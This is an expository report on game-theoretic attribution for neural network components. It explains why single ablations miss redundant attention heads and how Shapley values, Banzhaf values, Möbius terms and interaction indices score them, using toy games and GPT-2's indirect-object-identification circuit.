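# Shapley values, interaction indices and AND/OR decompositions for redundant neural network components

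## Why ablating one component at a time misjudges redundant components

The Shapley value, interaction indices and AND/OR decompositions come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players achieve together and how to divide the result among them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts, use these tools to score the parts. They treat the parts as players and the network's performance on some task as the result to divide.

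Researchers borrow scores from game theory because the usual experiment can miss the importance of redundant parts. In that experiment, a researcher switches off one part and measures how much worse the network does. If two parts can do the same job, switching off either one changes little, so both appear unimportant, even though switching off both may break the network. Game-theoretic scores draw on many experiments that switch off several parts together. These take more compute than switching off single parts, and researchers have to test how much of the missing importance the scores recover.

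### Components, ablation and baselines

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which its layers update one after another. An attention layer contains several attention heads. Each head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and it "attends" to a token to the degree that it draws information from it. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers, and their neurons transform the vector at a single token. Each head and neuron computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

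*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole layer down to one neuron. In this report, a component is a part that a researcher can switch off on its own, mostly a head or a neuron.

Switching off, or ablation, means replacing the component's output with something that carries no information about the current input, and letting the later layers run on the altered stream. The replacement is the baseline. Four are in common use:

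- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on some other input.
- Optimal ablation, from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, puts in a constant vector tuned to keep performance as high as possible.

The choice can change the scores considerably, but the logic of the problem is the same under all four.

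### The value function and two one-at-a-time scores

Let N be the set of all players. A coalition S is the set of players left running while the experimenter ablates the rest, and the value function v(S) is the model's performance in that state. So v(N) is the intact model's performance, and v(∅) is its performance with every player ablated. Parts of the network outside N always keep running. For example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ablated attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small and left the MLPs running. Their measure of a circuit, a set of components that together carry out some behaviour, is a value function because they ablate every head outside the circuit and average the model's performance over many prompts.

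Two scores need only one component to change state:

- removal effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)
- restoration effect of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

The removal effect is the loss from ablating one component in the intact model. The restoration effect is the gain from switching one component back on when all the others are off.

Interpretability papers often use the terms noising and denoising instead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines noising as copying a component's activation from a run on a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, to test whether the component is sufficient. Denoising is not always equivalent to measuring the restoration effect, because a denoised activation comes from a run in which every earlier component worked normally,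 so it includes their contributions. A component restored in a coalition computes its output afresh from a stream in which the earlier players are still ablated. The two experiments agree for components that work in parallel but can disagree completely for components in a chain.

### Four toy games

Four small games show what each score can and cannot detect. Three of them have two heads, A and B. In the OR game, either head is enough on its own. In the AND game, the model needs both. In the sum game, each head contributes 0.5 regardless of the other.

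| Coalition S | v(S), OR | v(S), AND | v(S), sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {B} | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth game is a majority vote of three heads, in which any two suffice.

| Coalition S | v(S), majority |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 |
| {A} | 0 |
| {B} | 0 |
| {C} | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 |
| {A, C} | 1 |
| {B, C} | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 1 |

Each one-at-a-time score is the difference between two values of v. In the OR game, for example, the removal effect of A is v({A, B}) − v({B}) = 1 − 1 = 0, and its restoration effect is v({A}) − v(∅) = 1 − 0 = 1.

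| Game | Removal effect, each head | Restoration effect, each head | Sum of removal effects | Loss from ablating all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The individual removal effects add up to the joint loss only in the sum game. The OR game is a case of redundancy. Its components can substitute for one another, so ablating them together does more damage than the sum of their removal effects. The AND game is a case of synergy. Its heads contribute more together than the sum of what each contributes alone, and the removal effects count the same unit of performance twice. The majority vote is both redundant, since ablating all three heads lowers performance by 1 although removing any one has no effect, and synergistic, since the three together contribute 1 although each alone contributes nothing.

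In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call three of these patterns OR, AND and ADDER gates. They prove that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. They therefore run both and compare the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

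This method is sensible, takes little compute, and sorts the three two-head games correctly. But on the majority vote, changing one head at a time has no effect in either direction. Chen and colleagues hold that any circuit is some combination of their gates, and a majority vote can be written as (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C). However, the network may not contain a separate component for each bracket where an experimenter could intervene.

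Some search methods do better than a plain sweep because they leave each discarded component ablated while they test the next one. In the OR game, such a greedy search drops A without loss, finds that B is now indispensable, and keeps it. In the majority vote, it drops A and keeps B and C. If it had started with C, it would have kept A and B. The search reliably finds a sufficient set of heads, but which heads are in the set depends on the order of testing, and the discarded head looks irrelevant. According to Chen and colleagues, this sort of incompleteness is why circuit-finding methods tend to return different circuits on different runs.

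A more general description helps here. The contribution of component i depends on its context, the coalition already running when i joins. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, define a gain for every possible context and keep track of the smallest gain, the largest, and the gain in the empty context, which is the restoration effect. For voter A in the majority game there are four contexts:

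- with nothing running, A adds 0
- with B running, A adds 1
- with C running, A adds 1
- with B and C running, A adds 0

The removal effect measures A's contribution only when all the other components are present, and the restoration effect only when none are. A contributes only when some, but not all, of the others are present. In a game with n players, each player has 2^(n−1) contexts, one for each subset of the other players. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so each head has about 10^43 contexts, which is too many to test.

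### A real case: indirect object identification

The standard test bed for redundant heads is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

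The circuit works roughly by finding the name that occurs twice and suppressing it. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it. At the second "John", induction heads use that information to attend to that word, while duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both routes provide the information that the name has occurred before, and where. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers three name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers make the name they attend to a less likely output, which Wang and colleagues speculate may be a hedge against confident mistakes.

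Wang and colleagues found the seventh group, the backup name movers, through a joint ablation. Each type of head seemed to exist in several copies, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search in the ablated model, looking for heads that now directly affected the logits, and labelled the eight strongest as backups. Four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers. The other four resemble them less; two of these, for example, attend equally to both names and copy both.

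Later papers call this self-repair, because components further along in the network compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so favors networks with spare capacity. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, since *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found attention layers compensating for one another in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it.

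The more recent *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the backups' contribution on its own prompts, where the logit difference before ablation is 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowers it by 0.28, about 11%. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together has 1.9 times the effect of the eleven individual ablations added up.

Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed only from a component's activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They construct a case in which the two components have the same values for all three quantities, so any such score must rate them alike. The OR game with an idle third head D illustrates a similar problem. A, B and D all have a removal effect of 0, and only ablating A and B together separates the useful heads from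 the useless one.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually compensate only partly for an ablated head, and cite a figure of about 70% from McGrath and colleagues. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes X to the right answer would still show an effect of about 0.3X. Single ablations will therefore understate a redundant head more often than they miss it altogether, and will distort the ranking of important heads more than the list of them. They measure the backup itself even less well, because it does little until the main head is ablated.

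Restoring one component at a time also fails to detect the name movers in the IOI circuit. Suppose, as a simplification, that the circuit needs one S-inhibition head and either of two name movers. Removing one name mover has no effect because the other is sufficient. Restoring one alone also has no effect, because it cannot distinguish Mary from John while the S-inhibition head is ablated. Two substitutes that depend on an earlier component therefore have zero removal and restoration effects, just like the components in the majority vote. Denoising would give a different answer, because the name mover's cached output was recorded while the S-inhibition head was working and already contains the right name.

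Testing some joint ablations doesn't guarantee testing the informative ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit was complete by removing the same subset of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the two logit differences. A large gap would mean that the whole model could use components missing from the circuit. Random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing one whole group of heads at a time. A greedy search for the worst case found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

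### Redundancy in transformers trained to sort

GPT-2 small is only one model, whereas *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) repeats its experiment on ten transformers, each trained from a different random initialisation. The transformers have four layers of four heads and were trained to sort lists of three to seven integers. They were tested on lists of eight to eleven integers, and an answer counted only if the whole sequence was right.

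Ye mainly asked whether the size of a component's gradient, which measures how strongly small changes to its weights affect the loss, is a good guide to its importance. Each network had 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLPs), and Ye called a component a Gradient Bloat if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation damage. Ablating one Gradient Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them jointly lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye reports the joint drop as 14 times the damage predicted from the individual results.

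The 14 is the joint drop of 43.8 points divided by the *average* individual drop of 3.1, but to measure redundancy, the joint drop should be compared with the sum of the individual drops. If four components each lowered accuracy by 3 points and did not interact, ablating them together would lower it by 12 points, and Ye's ratio would be 4. Ye does not state how many components each joint ablation covered, but the paper reports 35 heads of this kind over the ten seeds, or 3.5 per network. Their individual drops would then add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop is about four times that. In a separate experiment, Ye ablated only the top two Bloats in each network and accuracy fell by 25.4 points, again roughly four times the sum of two average drops. A factor of four still indicates substantial redundancy, but much less than a factor of 14 would.

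The individual figure is also low partly by construction, because a component had to rank low on ablation damage to qualify as a Bloat. And the averages hide a wide spread:

| Seed | Accuracy before ablation | Average individual drop (points) | Joint drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78% | 9.0 | 14 |
| 3030 | 72% | −1.3 | 10 |
| 4040 | 73% | −0.5 | 73 |
| 6060 | 72% | 2.7 | 72 |

In seeds 4040 and 6060, the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero, although removing a single component in seed 4040 had slightly improved accuracy on average. Seed 42 shows no sign of redundancy, because two single-component drops of 9 points add up to 18, more than the joint drop of 14.

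Ye concludes that the Bloats form a redundant circuit whose members compensate for one another. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to show this, because components can be redundant under an all-or-nothing measure even when none compensates for another. Suppose three heads each independently add one unit to the right answer's lead, and the model answers correctly whenever the lead is at least two. Under accuracy, this is the majority vote, since the answer stays right without any one head but becomes wrong without two. Ablating one head at a time would score the heads correctly if we measured the lead instead, because the lead is a sum game.

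## The Shapley value of a head or neuron

The removal and restoration effects each measure a component's contribution in just one context. The Shapley value averages the contribution over every context.

*A value for n-person games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the Shapley value to work out what a game is worth to each player. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied it to filters, the counterparts of neurons in image-recognition networks. Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation and did not retrain the network afterwards, since even light retraining for each coalition would take too much compute. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on neurons and on the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. An expert is a sub-network that processes only the tokens routed to it.

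### Two ways to write the formula

Start with every player ablated and switch the components on one at a time, in a random order. A component's contribution in that ordering is the change in performance at the moment it joins. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average of this change over all n! orderings:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over orderings of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

Many orderings place the same set S before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the same average is also a weighted sum over coalitions:

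φ(i) = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S plus i) − v(S)]

Component i is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 gets a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. For voter A in the majority game, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, {B} and {C} have 1/6 each, and {B, C} has 1/3. A adds 0, 1, 1 and 0 to these coalitions, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

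Only one context has size 0 and only one has size n − 1, so the restoration effect and the removal effect each have weight 1/n. With two players, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the removal effect has less than 1% of the weight.

A component's removal effect and Shapley value differ only when its contribution depends on what else is running, as it does for redundant heads. In the sum game, each head adds 0.5 in every context, so both scores are 0.5. This is a counterexample to a claim in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), which uses the same 1/n term to argue that removal effects cannot be Shapley values if any component also contributes in other contexts.

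### What the four axioms mean for a component

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other score satisfies four axioms at once:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the performance lost by ablating every player. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to 0, but a network with all its heads off may still score above or below zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two components that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score, however differently they work inside.
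- **Dummy.** A component that changes nothing in any context scores zero. Ghorbani and Zou's example is a neuron whose parameters are all zero. A dormant backup is not a dummy, because it adds something once the main head is off.
- **Additivity.** If the performance measure is a sum of two measures, a component's score is the sum of its scores on each. A head's score on a dataset is therefore the average of its scores on the individual prompts, provided that performance on the dataset is itself an average over prompts.

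*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of a single attention head among its three input channels. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Each channel is a player that carries information from either a clean or a corrupted prompt. Three players have only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values have a short exact formula. By efficiency, the three scores add up to the head's total importance.

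Shapley listed three axioms because his version of efficiency already includes the dummy axiom, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry shows. His proof covered superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Redundant components violate this condition. In the OR game, A and B are worth 1 each alone and only 1 together. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* proves uniqueness for all games, so the result also applies to redundant networks.

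The removal effect satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity, but not efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to the total effect of ablating all n players. Redundant heads can therefore all score near zero even when ablating them together reduces performance. Under efficiency, at least one player must score at least 1/n of the total reduction.

### What the value detects in the toy games

In the OR game, whichever head joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each head is first in half of the orderings, so each scores 0.5. In the AND game, the head that joins second adds 1, so each head also scores 0.5. Each head in the sum game scores 0.5, and each of the three voters scores 1/3. An idle head added to any of these games scores zero. The Shapley value therefore distinguishes the useful heads in the OR game from a useless one, while single ablations do not.

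The Shapley value also gives credit to components whose one-at-a-time scores are both zero, such as each of the two name movers in the simplified IOI circuit. The S-inhibition head and the two name movers can be added in six orders. The S-inhibition head completes the circuit in four of them and each name mover completes it in one, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

However, substitutes, partners and independent heads all score 0.5 in the two-head games, so the score does not show how components combine. A game with n players has 2^n values of v, and the Shapley value reduces them to n numbers. Dixit and colleagues write that redundancy between neurons "cannot be discerned from their individual contributions alone", and suggest analysing pairs.

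### How substitutes share credit

Suppose any one of k heads can do a job worth 1 on its own. Only the first head to join adds anything, and each head is first in 1/k of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k.

The Banzhaf value, the main alternative to the Shapley value, shrinks much faster as the number of substitutes grows. It is the unweighted average of a component's contribution over all 2^(n−1) contexts. One of k substitutes contributes only when all the others are off, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2^(k−1).

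| Interchangeable heads (k) | Removal effect, each | Shapley value, each | Banzhaf value, each | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 |

Eight indispensable heads would have the same Shapley and Banzhaf values as eight substitutes, but each indispensable head would have a removal effect of 1.

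The Banzhaf value weights contexts as if each other component were running with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. With 144 heads, about 95% of the weight falls on contexts in which between 60 and 83 of the others are running. Almost none falls on the nearly empty contexts, where a head with many substitutes would make a difference. The Shapley value gives every context size the same total weight, including the nearly empty ones.

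A ninth head that contributes 0.15 regardless of the others would score 0.15 on every measure and rank above all eight substitutes. A researcher who pruned the eight lowest-scoring heads would then lose 1 of the model's 1.15 units of performance. Shapley values still do better here than removal effects, because each substitute's 0.125 is clearly above the zero that an idle head would score. A Banzhaf value of 0.0078 could easily be mistaken for measurement noise.

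*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows the same difference in a less extreme game. The authors placed 20 possible sites for a facility and 50 customers at random on a map, and defined a coalition's value by how well its sites serve the customers. Sites with many customers nearby tended to have high Shapley values. High Banzhaf values often went to sites with both many customers and few rival sites nearby. A score that penalises substitutes suits Han and colleagues, who want to stop people who sell data from profiting by submitting copies, but it is a poor choice for finding backup heads.

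Shapley values also depend on how finely a researcher divides the network into players. Replacing A in the OR game with two identical copies leaves three substitutes with 1/3 of the credit each, so the copies together get 2/3, whereas A got 1/2. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, get the same shift in the AND game by splitting A into two pieces that are both needed. If A is split into k such pieces, their total share is k/(k + 1). If a behaviour needs one head and all of a hundred neurons, the neurons together get half the credit when counted as one player and 100/101 when counted separately, although the head is equally necessary in both cases.

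*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect for input features. Adding a feature that duplicates B changes the scores of both B and an unrelated feature A, even though the model behaves the same on real data. The Banzhaf value partly avoids this, because merging two players gives a player whose Banzhaf value is the sum of theirs. This property, called 2-efficiency, replaces efficiency among its axioms. Splitting a component in two therefore leaves its total unchanged, but splitting it into three or more can lower the total, for example to 3/8 in the AND game with three pieces.

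Treating a group as one player, so that its members join or leave a coalition together, solves the dilution problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that redefining the players is easy. The eight substitutes then score 1 as a group and the lone head scores 0.15, which is the right order. Burnat and Davidson tested this remedy on payments for training data. On their synthetic tasks, providers who submitted copies or near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times when the players were clusters of similar items.

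The groups are hard to find. Burnat and Davidson rely on outside evidence such as file hashes and similarity, which catches copies but not pieces of a dataset that look nothing alike. Researchers looking for substitute heads could similarly compare attention patterns, but half of the IOI circuit's backups only loosely resemble ordinary name movers. A wrong grouping is hard to notice from the score alone, because a group of one working head and seven idle ones also scores 1. Joint ablations would reveal which heads are substitutes, but then the grouping would be a result of the analysis and could not be its starting point.

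### A dormant backup

Real backup heads are rarely perfect substitutes. Suppose a primary head P performs a task with value 1, and a backup head B performs 90% of it when P is off and none of it when P is on. Then v(∅) = 0, v({P}) = 1, v({B}) = 0.9 and v({P, B}) = 1.

| Head | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

One objection is that B gets 45% of the credit even though, in the intact model, P moves the information and B is idle. The nearly equal scores would mislead anyone who wants to know how the model produced a particular answer.

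*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Applied to heads, it is meant to measure how much the network can rely on a component when an unpredictable set of the others is missing, not how active that component is in the intact model. By that standard, B is worth nearly as much as P. This standard is also more useful to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, since ablating P alone would leave 90% of it in place.

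Both sides are right about different questions, but we can't tell which situation a head is in from a Shapley value of 0.45 alone. Two independent heads that contribute 0.55 and 0.45 would have exactly the same Shapley values as P and B. Reporting the removal effect next to the Shapley value helps, because the two are equal for independent heads, while B has a removal effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.45. A gap of that size indicates that B's contribution depends on other components, though it does not identify them.

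One could instead average over only the orderings in which causes come before their effects, a proposal by Frye and colleagues that Kumar and colleagues discuss. A transformer's layers provide such an order. If B sits in a later layer than P, the only ordering left is P and then B, so P scores 1 and B scores 0. This answers the objection, but it hides the backup again. The consequence is worse in the simplified IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition head would always join before the name movers. It would add nothing and score zero, even though the circuit cannot work without it.

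### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Most published criticism concerns Shapley values for input features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application. Some of it does not apply to components. Kumar and colleagues discuss at length whether to fill in a missing feature using its correlations with the known ones. Doing so can give credit to features the model never uses. Ablating a head changes the computation itself, so a head with no causal effect gets no credit.

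Their concern about unfamiliar inputs does apply. Filling in features independently creates combinations that were absent from the training data, and the model's output on them may be poor evidence of how it treats real data. Ablating a random half of the heads likewise gives later layers inputs unlike any they were trained on. Roughly half of the Shapley value's weight falls on contexts in which fewer than half of the other components are active. Ghorbani and Zou found that performance falls to almost nothing once enough filters are off, so contributions in the contexts with the fewest active components are close to zero and hardly affect the scores. This partly eases the concern when the metric is accuracy, which cannot fall below zero. A logit difference has no lower bound and can move far in either direction in a badly damaged model.

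Three papers from 2023 criticize the average itself. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* constructs cases where features relevant to a prediction have a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant features have a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* defines a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one rule that explains the prediction and has no superfluous conditions. It proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* attributes part of the problem to coalitions that should not count towards a feature's importance, and concludes that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed".

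A component's Shapley value can be misleading because contributions of opposite sign cancel. Ghorbani and Zou inadvertently give an example when illustrating that their formula takes interactions into account. They imagine two neurons that help when both are present or both absent, and do harm when only one is present. If performance is 1 in the good states and 0 in the bad ones, each neuron contributes −1 when it joins first and +1 when it joins second. Both therefore have a Shapley value of zero, just like neurons that do nothing, even though removing either one alone lowers performance by 1. A head that writes a misleading signal and a later head that erases it could behave this way, in which case ablating each head separately would reveal their effects.

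This cancellation cannot happen if adding a component never lowers performance. Every contribution is then zero or positive, so a Shapley value of zero means the component adds nothing in any context. The verdict of "fundamentally flawed" is therefore too sweeping for components, but the condition often fails in practice, as with the IOI circuit's negative name movers. Recording each component's smallest and largest contributions as well as the average, as Aghilar and colleagues do, would reveal the cancellation.

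Kumar and colleagues also question additivity. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. Without additivity, the Shapley value is no longer the only option. Adding two games has no obvious meaning in many applications, but it has a fairly clear one here, since researchers routinely average performance over prompts. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) avoids the axiom by deriving the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's score not fall if its contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The proof assumes superadditive games, but the result extends to all games.

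Young points out that the proof needs only a weaker condition, that a player's score depends only on its own contributions. The removal effect and the Banzhaf value also meet this condition, and both are symmetric. They differ from the Shapley value in lacking efficiency, so efficiency is the axiom worth arguing about. It is plainly desirable when people divide a payment. For attention heads, which receive no payment, the case for efficiency rests on the guarantee that joint importance shows up somewhere in the scores.

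Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent features, each zero on average. Its expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so all features get equal credit, even if one is far larger than the rest. Heads that are all indispensable likewise get equal credit. But their removal effects are also equal, so no score computed from these ablations could rank them. This is a limitation of the experiment more than of the Shapley value.

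Kumar and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection, based on how people explain things. Each contribution is an explanation of the outcome with i in contrast to the outcome for the same coalition without i, and they doubt that averaging all these explanations makes sense. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature as the explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. They argue that dividing the credit among all three conflicts with this preference.

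If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the beetle example is the same game as the simplified IOI circuit. Temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the necessary cause does score much higher. The mutations also get some credit, which is useful to someone searching for substitutes. The objection is stronger against reading a Shapley value as the answer to any one of the questions. In particular, a Shapley value does not predict what a given ablation will do. For example, a head in the OR game scores 0.5, but ablating it alone does not change the output.

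There is better evidence that the ranking is useful for choosing several components to ablate. Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. Ablating the top 10 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while ablating 20 random filters made no difference. Mixtral solves about 65% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Dixit and colleagues found that ablating the 40 experts with the highest scores on arithmetic tasks reduced this to zero.

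These results show that high-scoring components matter, but not that low-scoring ones are dispensable. When Dixit and colleagues ablated the 70 lowest-scoring experts, accuracy fell by 14%, about as much as when they ablated a single high-scoring one. They attribute the modest loss to redundancy or to the model rerouting tokens among the remaining experts. A large group of substitutes could be at the bottom of such a ranking, and ablating the lowest-scoring components would not reveal it as long as one member of the group remained.

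## Interaction indices for pairs and groups

Every head in the OR, AND and sum games has a Shapley value of 0.5, so Shapley values cannot show whether two heads can substitute for each other, only work together or contribute independently. An interaction index can, because it scores a pair or larger group by how much its joint contribution differs from the sum of the parts.

### The second difference

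Take two heads i and j, and a context S that contains neither of them. Their second difference in that context is

v(S plus i and j) − v(S plus i) − v(S plus j) + v(S)

Grouping the same four values differently makes the meaning clearer:

[v(S plus i and j) − v(S plus j)] − [v(S plus i) − v(S)]

The left bracket is i's contribution when j is running, and the right bracket is i's contribution when j is off. The second difference is therefore how much running j changes i's contribution. Swapping i and j gives the same number.

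The two-head games have only one context, the empty one.

| Game | Calculation | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| AND | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | +1 |
| Sum | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 | 0 |

With two players, the second difference also equals the removal effect minus the restoration effect, so comparing noising with denoising classifies the two-head games correctly.

The second difference also resolves two cases that Shapley values left ambiguous. The primary head P and its dormant backup B have Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.45, the same as two independent heads that contribute those amounts. But the second difference is 1 − 1 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9 for P and B, and 0 for independent heads. The two neurons that help only when both are on or both are off have Shapley values of zero, like neurons that do nothing, but their second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

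In larger games, a pair's second difference depends on the context, meaning which other components are on. For example, the simplified IOI circuit needs an S-inhibition head and either of two name movers. While the S-inhibition head is off, neither name mover has any effect, so their second difference is 0. Once it is on, the name movers form an OR game and their second difference is −1. Testing the pair only in the empty context would miss this redundancy.

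GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and each pair has 2^142 contexts, or about 6 × 10^42. An interaction index has to combine a pair's second differences from all these contexts into one number, and the published indices weight them differently.

### The Möbius transform

The indices are easier to compare after rewriting v as a sum of separate terms, one for each group of heads. The term for a group T, written a(T), is the part of v(T) that no smaller subset of T accounts for. It can be built up from the bottom:

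- a(∅) = v(∅), the performance with every player off.
- a({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅), the restoration effect of i.
- a({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the second difference in the empty context.

Continuing in this way gives the Möbius transform, and adding the terms back up gives its inverse:

a(T) = Σ over R inside T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R)

v(S) = Σ over T inside S of a(T)

A coalition's performance is the sum of the terms for every group whose components are all running. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens show in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory* that the terms and the values of v determine each other, so the rewriting loses no information.

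| Game | Each single head | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | −1 | – |
| AND | 0 | 1 | – |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | −2 |

In the majority vote, any two heads are enough for a performance of 1. With all three heads running, the three pair terms add up to 3, but performance is still 1, so the triple term is −2.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, call a Möbius term an AND interaction because it contributes only when every member of the group is present. Their players are a network's input variables, such as the words of a sentence or the parts of an image. For example, "green hand" means a beginner only when both words appear. They acknowledge that the terms add up to the output for any function, so an exact sum is not evidence that the network works by detecting these groups. They therefore look for other evidence,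 such as whether a few large terms account for most of the output and recur across inputs.

If any one of eight redundant heads can do a job worth 1, every odd-sized group of heads has a term of +1 and every even-sized group has a term of −1. That makes 255 nonzero terms for a fact that OR interactions describe with one.

The Shapley value has a simple form in these terms. Consider a game worth 1 if every member of T is running and 0 otherwise, which game theorists call the unanimity game for T. By symmetry its members score the same, by the dummy axiom everyone else scores zero, and by efficiency the scores add up to 1. Each member therefore scores 1/|T|. Since v is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its Möbius term, additivity gives

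φ(i) = Σ over T containing i of a(T) / |T|

The Shapley value thus shares every Möbius term equally among its members. In the majority game, voter A gets half of each of its two pair terms and a third of the triple term, for a total of 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, as before.

The other scores for single components divide up the same terms differently.

| Score of component i | Share of a term with t members, including i |
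|---|---|
| Restoration effect | All of it if t = 1, otherwise none |
| Shapley value | 1/t |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(t−1) |
| Removal effect | All of it |

This explains why the removal effect is zero for redundant heads. In the OR game, head A's removal effect is the sum of its own term, +1, and the pair's term, −1. Its restoration effect includes only its own term, and its Shapley value is its own term plus half of the pair's term.

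### How the indices average over contexts

In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, asked what a score for a pair or group should look like. They started from three of the Shapley axioms, extended to groups: symmetry, dummy and linearity, which is a slightly stronger form of additivity. The dummy axiom now requires that a component whose contribution never changes has no interaction with anything. They proved that any index with these properties is a weighted sum of second differences, with weights that depend only on the size of the context. For larger groups, the second difference becomes

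Δ(T | S) = Σ over R inside T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(S plus R)

What remains is to choose the weights.

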